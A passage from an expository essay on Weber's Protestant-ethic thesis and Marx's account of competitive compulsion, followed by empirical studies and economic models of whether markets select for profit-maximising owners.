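Weber's historical evidence came from the American colonies. Preachers and graduates founded New England for religious reasons, with the help of craftsmen and small farmers. As early as 1632, people complained about calculating profit-seekers there. Large capitalists founded some of the colonies that later became Southern states as business ventures, but capitalism developed much less in them. Weber concluded that in this case the ethic came before the economic system. The comparison gives his conclusion some support, but it cannot isolate the effect of religion because the two regions also differed in climate, crops and labour.

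Weber thought that adaptation to the market might be enough to explain the attitude in his own day. The most energetic businessmen he knew of were usually indifferent or even hostile to the Church, and they resented its attempts to influence economic life as much as they resented state regulation.

### A cloak, a cage or a shell?

Weber returned to this contrast at the end of the book, writing, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." He attributed the compulsion to the technical and economic conditions of machine production, which determined the life of everyone born into the system, including people outside business. He thought the compulsion might last until people had burnt the last ton of coal.

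Weber did not explain in these pages how machines compel people. Marx's figures for spinning suggest one way: an owner who needs capital equal to eight times his wage bill cannot easily leave his machines idle or fall behind his rivals. Weber was more interested in what became of the sense of duty. He wrote that people who could not connect their work with any higher value generally stopped trying to justify it, and that in the United States the pursuit of wealth often resembled a sport. He did not claim to know how long this would last, and he allowed that new prophets might arise or old ideals might revive.

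Baxter had said that care for possessions should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak that he could throw off at any moment. According to Weber, fate had turned this cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. Parsons translated the phrase as "iron cage", though *Gehäuse* can mean a shell, a casing or a housing.

Baehr found that Parsons gave two different accounts of this choice. In a 1975 letter, Parsons did not remember knowing that the Puritan writer John Bunyan had used the phrase. In 1979 he was fairly sure that he had looked at Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* while translating, and that it had influenced him. The iron cage in Bunyan's story holds a despairing man who has turned away from God. Baehr thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the people Weber feared would live in the *Gehäuse* are pleased with themselves and believe they have reached a new height of civilisation.

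Baehr also points out that nobody wears a cage, but a shell could plausibly replace a cloak. If Weber had wanted a cage, he could have written *eiserner Käfig*. Baehr's main objection is that a prisoner in a cage remains who he was and can leave if someone opens the door, whereas a shell is part of the creature that lives in it.

Competition can make owners act against their values, as the cage image suggests, or change those values, as the shell image does. A baker might open on Sundays against her conscience, or she might come to enjoy Sunday trading. On Baehr's reading, Weber feared the change of values more than the constraint.

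Weber's words support both readings, since he also wrote that people are *forced* to work in a calling. The sociologist Richard Swedberg, who prefers "iron cage", told Baehr that he took the image to express the suffering of ordinary industrial workers. Baehr accepts that the phrase conveys some of what Weber meant. In a 1917 essay, Weber used a similar image and argued that abolishing private capitalism would not break the steel shell of industrial work, because state officials would then run everything. He therefore did not think competition alone sustained it.

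### Did Protestantism make people richer?

Weber claimed that Protestant teaching helped to create the spirit of capitalism, and that capitalism, once established, keeps people working in that spirit without the teaching. Economists have mostly tested the first claim, usually by asking the simpler question of whether Protestant places became richer. Weber himself began with figures from the German state of Baden, where Protestants earned more than Catholics and more often attended technical schools.

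Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong?*, compared 452 counties of Prussia, the largest German state, using census and tax records from the 1870s and 1880s. About two-thirds of Prussians were Protestant. Places that were already richer or poorer may have been more likely to convert in the sixteenth century, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore used each county's distance from Wittenberg, the town from which Luther's teaching had spread. The Protestant share of a county fell by about 9.5 percentage points with every 100 kilometres from the town, and they compared counties using only the differences in religion that this distance predicted. The method assumes that distance affected prosperity only through religion. To support this assumption, they showed that distance was unrelated to several signs of development before 1517, such as schools, universities and the growth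 of towns.

Becker and Woessmann found that Protestantism made counties more prosperous. It also raised literacy, which was about 19 percentage points higher in an entirely Protestant county than in an entirely Catholic one. Luther had wanted every child to learn to read the Bible, and that skill also let people read contracts. Becker and Woessmann then estimated how much of the economic difference would remain if literacy had been equal.

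| Advantage of an entirely Protestant county | Total | After allowing for literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax per person (average: 2 marks) | 0.59 marks | 0.12 marks |
| Teachers' incomes | 10.5% | −1.4% |
| Share of workers outside agriculture | 8.2 points | −0.9 points |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Schooling may therefore explain the whole Protestant advantage, without harder work or greater thrift. But the estimates are imprecise. For income tax, the margin of error allows a remaining difference of more than half a mark, which is nearly the entire effect. Becker and Woessmann also could not independently measure literacy's effect on income, so they tried a range of plausible values. A comment with the same title, *Was Weber Wrong?*, points out that their paper does not settle whether Protestants had a distinct work ethic.

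Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, studied a much longer period. He followed the populations of 272 cities from 1300 to 1900, all in the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mostly German states that lasted until the early nineteenth century. He used a city's size as a sign of its prosperity, since successful cities attracted people from the countryside. Local rulers usually chose their subjects' religion, so the people in a Protestant city were not simply those who found Protestantism appealing. Cantoni compared how Protestant and Catholic cities grew before and after the Reformation.

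Cantoni found almost no difference. In his simplest comparison, Protestant cities were about 2 per cent larger after 1517 than otherwise expected, which could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a larger effect in later centuries. At its upper limit, Protestant cities would have been between 22 and 49 per cent larger, which he translates into a productivity advantage of roughly 11 to 22 per cent. He calls this minor, although it would matter to a merchant who competes on price. The result held when he used distance from Wittenberg, as Becker and Woessmann had done, and he reported it again in the published paper (Cantoni 2015).

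The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the Prussian counties were rural, and the income tax records leave out the 26 largest cities. Cantoni suggests that literacy mattered most when industry spread outside the old urban centres in the late nineteenth century. Many Catholics in the cities could already read.

Both studies test Lutheranism better than they test the teaching Weber emphasised. In the early nineteenth century, 94 per cent of Prussian Protestants were Lutherans, whereas Weber's argument relied mainly on Calvinists and Puritans. Cantoni tested 21 Calvinist cities separately and found no advantage there either, but the sample is small and includes no cities from Baxter's England or Franklin's America. He accepts that smaller religious groups may have had an ethic that favoured growth.

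Prosperity is also only indirect evidence of what people value. Cantoni cites a survey study by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2003), which found that Catholics were more likely than Protestants to teach their children thrift and to view competition favorably. That is the reverse of what a simple version of Weber's thesis predicts. But the survey describes modern believers, and Weber thought the religious basis of the ethic had died away long before.

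### If religion was not the cause

Weber could be right about the linen merchants even if he was wrong about the Puritans. If the young man had learned his methods from an English competitor, had debts to repay, or enjoyed work, the older merchants would still have faced the same low prices and the same choice between longer hours and a smaller income. Weber's claim about capitalism's persistence requires a market in which an ambitious owner can take customers from the others, whatever the source of his ambition.

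Puritans may also have created the spirit of capitalism, while later owners with comfortable profits could ignore it and stay in business. Weber would then be right about where the attitude came from but wrong to think that competition enforces it.

A comparison of Protestants and Catholics also cannot easily settle the second claim. If competition makes everyone in a trade work and save in much the same way, differences between the two groups should shrink, even if one group started working and saving that way first. But the differences would also be small if religion had never mattered. Cantoni tested whether Catholic cities had caught up by imitating Protestant neighbours. He compared areas where Protestants and Catholics lived close together with areas where nearly everyone had the same religion, and found no difference in the results. This is evidence against local imitation, but not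 against pressure from competitors in distant markets.

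## Do Marx and Weber describe the same compulsion?

A spinner whose rivals cut their prices is in much the same position as a linen merchant who loses customers to an energetic young man. Each can adapt, accept a smaller income or leave the trade. Derek Sayer, in *Capitalism and Modernity*, finds "remarkable consonances" between Marx's and Weber's accounts of modern life. But Marx and Weber disagreed about what, besides competition, makes people behave as they do, and therefore about what could free them.

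### Means that turn into ends

The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in a 1932 essay that Marx and Weber had studied the same reversal, in which people create businesses, accounts and offices to meet their needs and then have to adapt their lives to them. Michael Löwy, who quotes Löwith at length in New Politics' *Marx and Weber*, finds this idea throughout both men's work. Marx wrote in his early manuscripts that the more a worker puts into his labour, the more powerful the world of objects he makes becomes, and the poorer he becomes himself. Weber thought it irrational, from the standpoint of personal happiness, for people to exist for their business instead of the business existing for them. In a 1918 lecture he connected this with what socialists called the domination of things over human beings.

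According to Löwith, Weber said that he and Marx agreed on the problem but judged it differently. Löwy describes the difference as one of hope. Marx expected a revolution to overcome capitalism, while Weber was resigned to a system he thought inevitable.

But Marx and Weber could agree about the reversal without agreeing about its cause. A spinner may treat the growth of his mill as an end in itself because he would otherwise lose the mill, or because thirty years of work have left him with no other interests. Suppose that a new law gives him the only mill in the country. If he feared his rivals, he can now work less, but if he had lost his other interests, he will work as much as before. Weber's account covers both cases, while Marx's workshop example explains only the spinner who feared his rivals, though Marx also attributed some of the drive to expand to capital itself.

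### Who is compelled, and by what?

For Marx, prices and the growing scale of production compel the capitalist, and having no other way to make a living compels the worker. Weber thought the compulsion also had other sources, including calculation, so he applied it to people outside business as well. Löwy points out that Weber saw the same kind of rationality in private firms and state administration, and thought the pursuit of efficiency regardless of the consequences made both more bureaucratic. A tax clerk, for example, has no competitors but still works by files, rules and targets he did not choose.

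Upbringing could also teach people to feel an obligation to their work. The Pietist women whom German employers valued had learned it at home and would presumably have felt it under any employer. This is why Weber's account includes a change of values as well as constraint and displacement. Marx had less need to include one, because his capitalist can accumulate even if he hates doing it.

### "Masterless slavery"

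Weber made his strongest statement about constraint in *Economy and Society*, a treatise he left unfinished when he died in 1920. He described the position of workers and debtors under capitalism as "masterless slavery", a phrase he took from the economist Adolph Wagner. A priest can urge a slave's master to be merciful. But someone who borrows from a mortgage bank in effect owes money to the investors who hold the bank's bonds, and these two groups keep changing and never meet. Weber concluded that people could usefully debate the ethics of the institution but not the conduct of the individuals in it, who had to act as the market required or face economic ruin.

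Marx's refusal to blame individual capitalists rests on similar reasoning. But both men's arguments depend on how close to ruin an owner is. A lender who needs 4 per cent to cover his costs can let some borrowers off if he charges 5, but not if competitors force him down to 4.

Weber's examples also include less impersonal markets, such as the old linen trade, in which competitors were on friendly terms until the young man arrived. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic*, an article in the journal *Max Weber Studies*, argues that Weber applied the idea of the impersonal market inconsistently, and that his descriptions of actual trading imply a different model. It seems best to treat "masterless slavery" as an extreme.

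### How it began and how it might end

Weber believed that a religious ethic had helped to start the process. Marx emphasised violence, and used the term "primitive accumulation" for the conquest, slave trading and plunder that had supplied much of the first capital. As Löwy notes, Marx also mentioned a connection between capitalism and English Puritanism in the *Grundrisse*, but gave it much less importance than Weber did.

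Marx's and Weber's explanations are compatible. Plunder could account for some of the money, and religion for the attitude of the people who reinvested it instead of buying estates. Löwith thought that Weber's explicit criticisms of Marxism applied to a cruder theory than Marx's, developed by later Marxists who reduced everything to economics. If he was right, Marx and Weber disagreed less about whether ideas can affect an economy than about how much effect this religious idea had.

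Their disagreement about the future is harder to resolve. Marx looked forward to a free association of producers, who would own and run production together. If the state took over every cotton mill and put the spinners in charge, no rival could undersell them, so they could vote to work shorter hours and accept making less yarn. Weber would have replied that somebody must still administer the mills, and that the spinners would depend on those officials as they had once depended on the owners. He could be right about the officials even if Marx was right that the pressure to expand would end. Both accounts imply that one well-meaning owner cannot end the compulsion alone.

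### Do markets use up the values they need?

Marx and Weber both thought that an established capitalist economy could keep going whether or not people believed in it. Critics have replied that capitalism relies on habits such as thrift, honesty and loyalty, which competition may not produce and could even destroy. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) sorts more than two centuries of argument about this into four positions.

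| | Good for market society | Bad for market society |
|---|---|---|
| Markets dominate | Commerce makes people honest, reliable and peaceable | Markets wear away the morals they depend on |
| Older values and institutions survive | They leave a society with a greater variety of ideas | They hold capitalism back |

The belief that commerce improves people was common in the eighteenth century. Hirschman's most detailed example is a handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard wrote that a merchant learns to be honest and prudent because he can't succeed otherwise. Even if he doesn't give up his vices, he hides them for fear of damaging his credit. Franklin's advice about the creditor who listens for the debtor's hammer rests on the same reasoning.

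The economist Fred Hirsch argued the opposite in 1976. He thought that a market economy needs truthfulness, trust and restraint, that these virtues rest to a considerable extent on religious belief, and that the market's emphasis on individual advantage weakens that belief. Hirschman suggested that Ricard and Hirsch could both be right, because markets might use up moral habits and renew them at the same time, just as a firm both spends and earns money.

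Hirschman also explained why economists who favoured markets had rarely claimed that trade builds trust. Their ideal was perfect competition, in which many anonymous buyers and sellers accept the going price and have no reason to bargain or get to know one another. Trade can create lasting ties only where competition falls short of this ideal. If so, trade is least likely to make an owner a better person in the markets that leave him the least choice.

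Another possibility is that markets barely change older values. Hirschman cites Martin Wiener, who argued in 1981 that England's industrial spirit flourished only briefly, around 1850, before middle-class intellectuals with the ideals of the landed gentry turned against it. Hirschman declined to judge whether this was true. If Wiener was right, his account is a problem for Weber, who expected people with the wrong attitude to disappear from business. Weber might have answered that a manufacturer's son who preferred country life did disappear from business, even if he left by choice.

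### Schumpeter and the family motive

Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian-born economist who taught at Harvard, thought capitalism was likely to undermine itself by weakening the family. He argued this in a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942). A journal reprinted much of that chapter in 1988 as *Schumpeter on the Disintegration of the Bourgeois Family*.

Schumpeter began by asking why many businessmen, whom economists assumed to be self-interested, worked and invested for returns they would not live to enjoy. His explanation was that the typical businessman had worked and saved mainly for his wife and children, and hoped to found an industrial dynasty.

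But under capitalism people also learned to weigh advantages against disadvantages in their home lives. Children took up money, comfort and freedom, and except on farms they no longer brought in income. A large house came to seem more trouble than it was worth when a couple could live in an apartment and entertain at a restaurant. Mass production let people buy most of what they really wanted for much less than a grand household had cost. A businessman without a family to provide for had less reason to seek a very high income, and he planned ahead only for roughly his own lifetime. Schumpeter concluded that capitalism "derives its energy from extra-capitalist patterns of behavior" that it was bound to destroy.

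Suppose a machine costs £1,000 and brings in £80 a year for 25 years. A spinner who is thinking of his children counts on the full £2,000. A childless spinner who expects to live for ten more years counts on only £800, so he won't buy the machine unless he expects to resell it. If he can sell it when he retires, a buyer content with a 5 per cent return would pay about £830 for the remaining fifteen years of income, which makes the purchase worthwhile. An owner who can sell can therefore invest for the long term without caring about the long term himself. But the buyer's £830 has to come from somebody's savings, so Schumpeter's argument still applies to owners as a group.

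Marx could reply that competition sets a minimum that owners must reinvest, whether or not they have grandchildren to provide for. Even if he were childless, the spinner would still have to reinvest £500 of his £2,000 profit to keep up. This is a good answer for a single owner, but it is weaker if every owner loses interest in accumulating at once, because the £500 depends on how fast the spinner's rivals are growing. If all the owners began to spend more and invest less, the minimum would grow more slowly and the pressure on each of them would ease. But one newcomer with large ambitions and access to credit could restore that pressure.

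Weber had already questioned the family motive. He described restless businessmen who might have said they were providing for their grandchildren, but who would have gone on accumulating even if they had none.

Schumpeter admitted that he could not measure the decline he described. He suggested that the nearest indicator was the proportion of marriages with one child or none. The reprint's editors note that Western birth rates rose dramatically soon after his book appeared, and that capitalism after the Second World War proved much more vigorous than he had seemed to expect. Birth rates later fell again, as his theory predicts. But he wrote that a century was a "short run" in these matters, which makes the theory difficult to refute. He accepted that in his own day competition was still a major factor in business, and that family shareholdings still made many executives behave like the old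 owner-managers.

### Bell and the pleasures of consumption

In *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976), the American sociologist Daniel Bell argued that the way firms sell their goods threatens capitalism, because firms need people to be disciplined at work but self-indulgent when they shop. He attached particular importance to buying on instalments, which let people have what they wanted without saving for it first, so thrift lost much of its purpose. In Bell's account, businesses use advertising and credit to encourage people to give in to the worldly temptations that Wesley feared.

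Hirschman compared arguments of this kind to the old story that virtue made Rome rich and luxury then destroyed it, which historians had long since stopped accepting as an explanation of Rome's fall. His main objection was that they make everything depend on personal saving and ignore company saving, technical innovation and entrepreneurial skill. This also counts against Schumpeter's argument about the family, because a company can reinvest part of its profit even if its shareholders and directors all live extravagantly.

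Marx's reasoning suggests another reply, which is that a love of shopping may strengthen the compulsion to work while it weakens the belief in work. Someone who bought his furniture on credit needs his wages more than someone who saved for it, so he is less likely to stay home from work on Monday. An owner with a taste for luxury must still match his rivals' prices.

Bell's argument is a bigger problem for Weber, who believed that wages alone could not produce careful, skilled work. If people work only to pay for their pleasures, their work may get worse. But someone who pursues wealth as a sport, as Weber thought Americans often did, may work as hard as a Puritan while still spending money on pleasures.

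### Does capitalism need a justification?

The French scholars Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello object more directly to the idea that compulsion is enough. *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2006) summarises their book of the same name, published in French in 1999. They call capitalism "an absurd system" in many ways, because wage-earners give up what they produce and capitalists are chained to a process that never ends. Few people stand to make much money from it, yet modern firms need people, especially managers, to be committed to their work and not just turn up. Boltanski and Chiapello use "spirit of capitalism" for the ideology that justifies this commitment, whereas Weber had meant an attitude towards making money.

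In their view, a successful justification has to offer people something exciting, some security for themselves and their children, and a reason to think the system is fair. Capitalism's own aims can't supply all this, so its justifications borrow ideas from its critics. For example, capitalism after the Second World War incorporated a significant role for the state in the economy. These justifications also restrain owners, since they imply that some ways of making a profit are illegitimate.

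To study how the justification had changed, Boltanski and Chiapello compared about 50 French management texts from 1959–1969 with about 50 from 1989–1994. The earlier texts promised managers promotion on merit and a career within one large firm. The later ones attacked hierarchy and offered a series of projects that would each make a person more employable. Sebastian Budgen explains in *A New Spirit of Capitalism*, his review of their book, that team-working and flatter management partly met the demands of critics influenced by the protests of 1968. These changes defused a challenge that had reached even firms' own younger managers.

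The texts are good evidence of what consultants told managers but weaker evidence of what managers believed, and they cannot show that firms would have failed without a new justification. Boltanski and Chiapello also describe a good deal of compulsion. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Verso), they attribute employers' renewed control over work after 1968 to the reorganisation of firms and to mass unemployment, which they blame mainly on the transfer of production to low-wage countries. Marx would have found this easy to explain, since an employee who can't find another job has reason to stay even if he thinks his present one is unfair.

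Weber would have had to concede more. He thought people could keep working without a justification, but also that demanding jobs needed workers with a sense of duty, like the Pietist women. If firms still need that sense of duty, and fewer people now learn it from religion, something else has to encourage it.

Boltanski and Chiapello rely on competition to explain the behaviour of capitalists themselves. They include it in their definition of capitalism and say that the constant threat from rivals makes self-preservation a very strong motive to accumulate. But that motive applies only to owners who want to stay in business. An owner who is tired of his mill can sell it and live on the proceeds. Competition may then force the buyer to expand, but it doesn't explain why he wanted a mill.

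## When does a market remove owners who do not maximise profit?

A mill owner can pursue his own aims in two ways. He can run the mill in a way that lowers its profit, for example by paying more than the going wage. Or he can maximise its profit and spend the money on a chapel instead of new machines. Marx and Weber expected both to be costly under competition, but neither worked out how much an owner could afford to give up or how long he would last. Since 1950, economists have tried to answer these questions with models of market selection, the process by which some firms or investors gain capital and others lose it, whatever they intended.

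### Positive profit or maximum profit?

The American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. He compared business to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. If every mill in a trade pays generous wages, those wages alone don't put any of the mills at risk.

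Alchian doubted that firms could try to maximise profit when the future is uncertain. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of loss, and then neither is simply the maximum. He therefore set aside owners' intentions and asked which owners would survive. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving, although the travellers did not know. If the petrol stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be found there instead, even if no driver changes route.

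Alchian also gave a business example. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells an investigator that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour. In the same way, displacement alone could make a trade more devoted to profit while every owner in it kept the values he started with.

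Alchian also warned against reading too much into a firm's long life. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Even if a firm has lasted a century, we cannot tell from its age alone whether it had good values, good management or a long lucky streak.

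In 1953 Milton Friedman made a stronger claim, that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profit (quoted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley's 2007 survey of the debate). He argued that a business whose conduct fits this assumption will prosper and expand, while any other business will tend to lose resources and can last only if somebody keeps adding more from outside.

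The two views differ mainly over how good an owner's rivals are. Stephen Enke, whom Blume and Easley also discuss, argued in 1951 that active competition raises the standard until only firms that have almost maximised their profit survive. He made an exception for isolated monopolies. Owners with outside resources, which Friedman mentioned, are another exception. For example, a spinner who has inherited railway shares can run his mill at a loss for as long as the dividends cover the loss.

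### Firms that grow out of their own profits

Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, turned Friedman's reasoning into a model in which firms expand by reinvesting their earnings. The most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually make up nearly the whole industry. Blume and Easley explain that this result assumes that prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one way of doing business is the most profitable throughout.

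Prices usually change as an industry changes. A growing firm sells more of its product, which drives down the price, so the method that was most profitable last year may not be this year. Nelson and Winter recognised this problem, and Blume and Easley (2002) worked out how much difference it makes in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. Each capitalist in their model owns one firm and can expand it only with money he has kept from earlier sales. He cannot borrow or invest in anyone else's firm.

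Friedman's claim holds in this model for owners who are equally patient. If one of them maximises profit and consistently earns a higher return, the other's share of the capital shrinks towards zero. But patience can make up for a lower return. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. In Blume and Easley's examples, an owner with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of his revenue in the firm and consumes the rest.

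Suppose a hard employer turns every £100 into £110 over a year and keeps 90 per cent of it in his mill. He starts the next year with £99. A generous employer turns £100 into only £108, because she pays better wages, but she lives plainly and keeps 95 per cent in her mill. She starts the next year with £102.60. If this continues, her mill grows while his shrinks, although his is more profitable. An owner can therefore run a firm on her own principles if she takes correspondingly less out of it for herself. Baxter's Puritans, who worked hard and spent little, could have afforded some generosity of this kind.

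An owner who is the only producer of something has even more room to forgo profit. As her firm shrinks, her product becomes scarce and its price rises, which brings her return back up. Blume and Easley found that such a firm cannot disappear, however badly its owner runs it, as long as people still want what it makes.

Changing prices can also ruin owners who do maximise profit. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, firms make two goods that people like to consume together, such as bread and butter. From one unit of materials, a specialist baker makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and a specialist dairy makes 0.05 of bread and 1 of butter. Of two less specialised firms, one makes 0.9 of bread and 0.15 of butter, and the other makes 0.3 of bread and 0.7 of butter. The specialists are more efficient, since dividing the same materials between them in the right proportion can produce more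 of both goods than either of the other firms makes.

But the specialists do not settle on the right combination. When the baker has too much capital, he makes so much bread that its price collapses, and he loses money while the dairy does well. In the next period there is too much butter. If people are reluctant enough to replace one good with the other, these swings never die away. In extreme cases, both specialists lose all their capital and only the two less efficient firms survive. A firm that gains 50 per cent one year and loses 50 per cent the next has only three-quarters of its capital left, so it falls behind one that breaks even in both years.

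Blume and Easley point out that the specialists would win if they merged, because a single owner would divide the capital sensibly between bread and butter. A newcomer who brings the baker's superior method into a market of less specialised firms can lose everything, even if he starts with a third of the capital. This is a problem for Friedman, since all four firms maximise profit with the methods they have. But the same price swings can also ruin an owner with other aims.

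### Why a firm that maximises its payouts eventually fails

The models so far leave out bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999) included it in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. They proved that a firm run to maximise profit will almost surely fail eventually, while some firms run in other ways may last forever.

The firm starts with a stock of capital. Earnings add to the stock and losses reduce it. The owner can also reduce it by withdrawing money for himself and his investors. The firm fails if its capital reaches zero.

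In this model, Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value today of everything the owner will withdraw, with later withdrawals discounted at the market rate of interest. They don't define it as the firm's lifetime earnings because an owner who wanted to maximise those would never withdraw anything, since every withdrawal brings failure closer, and his investors would receive nothing.

An owner who maximises profit in this sense keeps a pound in the firm if it is worth more there than outside. A pound left in the firm helps protect the firm against a run of losses and may also earn more, so when capital is low it is worth more than a pound in the owner's hand. This advantage shrinks as capital grows and disappears at a level that Dutta and Radner call *b\**. The owner withdraws nothing while capital is below *b\** and immediately pays out anything above it.

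The ceiling makes the firm certain to fail over an unlimited future, because capital never rises above *b\** and a long enough run of losses can always use it up. The chance of such a run may be tiny at any given time, but the firm keeps facing it and never builds a larger reserve.

An owner who withdraws a steady amount, smaller than the firm's average earnings, may escape this fate. His capital tends to grow, and the larger it becomes, the less likely a run of losses is to exhaust it. For a firm whose earnings do not depend on its size, the probability that it never fails is

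1 − *e*^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

where *y* is the capital at the start, *m* the average earnings per year, *w* the yearly withdrawal and *s* the variance of yearly earnings, which measures how much they fluctuate. If *w* is as large as *m*, the probability is zero.

Suppose a mill starts with £10,000 in reserve and earns an average of £2,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £4,000, so losses are common. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the profit-maximising ceiling on its reserves is about £16,750 according to Dutta and Radner's equations.

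| What the owner withdraws | Chance that the mill never fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| £1,000 a year | 71% |
| £1,500 a year | 46% |
| £2,000 a year | 0 |
| Everything above £16,750 (maximum profit) | 0 |

The profit-maximising mill is certain to fail, but it lasts about 116 years on average. Its owner will not live that long, so maximising profit may still serve him very well. His withdrawals have a present value of about £32,700. A more cautious owner who takes a steady £1,000 a year gets about half as much, £16,100, but his mill has a good chance of lasting for ever.

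Dutta and Radner found that investors may still back such a cautious owner, provided that some firms are more productive than others. Investors want the market rate of return, so an owner whose firm could pay more can give up the excess without losing their support. In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, the owner runs the firm just as a profit-maximiser would and pays the investors their return, but leaves his own share in the business. Investors could insist on maximum profit only if an unlimited number of equally good firms could open immediately. If competitors need time to copy the best methods, some owners can still choose not to maximise profit.

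Over time, cautious firms come to outnumber profit-maximising ones. Suppose ten profit-maximising mills and ten cautious mills open every year, all like the one above, and each cautious mill pays out £1,000 a year. The number of profit-maximising mills levels off at about 1,160, because they eventually fail as fast as new ones open. About seven in ten cautious mills never fail, so their number keeps growing. Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time practically all surviving firms would be ones that had not maximised profit.

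Under this result, firms that retain their earnings are more likely to survive than firms that maximise payouts to owners. Owners who spend their profit on other things have no such advantage. A new roof for the chapel comes out of the mill's capital just as a dividend does, so an owner who pays for one every year has the same reason to worry about a run of losses. The owner most likely to survive leaves nearly everything in the business, much like Marx's personified capital. Dutta and Radner therefore contradict Friedman more than they contradict Marx.

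Dutta and Radner's model does not confirm Marx's explanation, though, because the danger to the firm comes from bad luck and its earnings do not depend on what rivals charge. They mention their own early work on competition for customers, in which profit-maximisers were not certain either to win or to fail. They also left out takeovers. A firm with a very large reserve may attract a buyer who wants to pay the money out, and they thought this threat might limit how much cautious owners could keep.

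The number of surviving firms can also be a poor guide to who holds the capital. Dutta and Radner cite a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which most firms are eventually ones that aim to survive, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Firms that gain by harming their rivals

Alchian pointed out that a firm needs only to be better than its actual competitors. An owner can therefore improve his relative position by making his rivals worse off, even if this lowers his own profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can help a firm outlast competitors that maximise profit.

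Suppose two mills supply a town and each makes £2,000 a year. One then produces more yarn than would maximise its profit, which lowers the price for both. Its own profit falls only to £1,800, because its extra sales partly make up for the lower price, while its rival's falls to £1,300. If a bad year then costs each mill £1,500, only the rival makes a loss. The mill that overproduces is less likely to survive than it was before, but still more likely to survive than its rival.

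Schaffer's argument works only for firms with market power, meaning firms large enough to affect the price. One small mill among thousands could double its output without noticeably changing the price. Marx's strongest capitalists were large, so the argument may apply best to markets where competition has already reduced the number of firms.

It also shows that giving up profit does not always put an owner at a disadvantage, because his choice may raise his rivals' costs too. An owner who builds cottages for his workers bears the cost alone. If he raises wages instead, and the other mill has to match them to keep its spinners, some of the cost falls on the rival. An owner with good intentions and some market power may therefore do better with aims that are expensive for everyone in the trade.

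### From firms to the people who own them

A badly run firm can survive if somebody is willing to fund it. In a version of Blume and Easley's model with a capital market, inferior firms never open if all investors correctly foresee what each firm will earn, because nobody funds them. If some investors are mistaken, inferior firms can continue for as long as those investors have money to put in.

The same reasoning applies to an investor who is not mistaken but accepts a lower return because he likes how a mill treats its workers. The mill's future depends on whether he keeps his wealth, so we have to track his wealth as well as the firm's performance to find out whether competition removes his values from the economy.

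Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which people keep their wealth in the long run. They assumed complete markets, in which people can make a bargain about any possible future event, for example by buying a claim that pays out only if next year's cotton harvest fails. They found that in such an economy, a person's patience and the accuracy of his beliefs determine whether he survives, meaning that his consumption does not shrink towards zero over time.

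*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a simple example of how inaccurate beliefs lose money. Suppose good and bad harvests are equally likely. One investor knows this, and another thinks that 60 per cent of harvests will be good. Each divides his investments between good and bad harvests in proportion to how likely he thinks each is. After every good harvest, the mistaken investor's wealth rises by a fifth relative to the other's, and after every bad one it falls by a fifth. One good and one bad harvest therefore leave him with 96 per cent of his former relative wealth. Over a century of annual harvests, half of them good, it falls to about 13 per cent of its starting level.

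An investor with mistaken beliefs can make up for his errors by saving more. If he keeps 98 per cent of his wealth invested each year and the accurate investor keeps only 95 per cent, he ends up with nearly everything. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a "survival index", the logarithm of a person's discount factor minus a measure of the error in his beliefs. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually holds almost none of the wealth.

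The index does not include a person's other tastes. How well he does depends on how much he spends now and how much he leaves invested, not on whether he spends it on paintings, wine or the poor. In an economy of limited size, his dislike of risk makes no difference either. A man who is saving to build a cathedral in two hundred years will do as well as one who loves money for its own sake, if they are equally patient and equally well informed. In these conditions, the market selects for patience, and an unselfish person may be as patient as a greedy one.

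The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley constructed an example with a single asset that doubles the money invested in it. One investor knows this, while another wrongly believes that it will triple his money. The optimist saves more because he expects a better return, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against him. The accurate investor's share of their joint wealth falls from half to less than 2 per cent in ten periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the logic is familiar from Weber, since people who overestimate what saving will bring, in this life or the next, can end up richer than people who judge it correctly.

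The conclusion is also less secure in an economy that grows without limit, where people's willingness to shift consumption from one year to another affects who survives. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found another exception when there are many investors with different opinions. If there are enough of them, one will always turn out to have been right by luck, and may look wise afterwards, as in Alchian's coin-tossing game. A group of mistaken investors can then take all the wealth from a group who knew the true odds, if the mistaken group collectively saves more.

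### Does the most patient family end up with everything?

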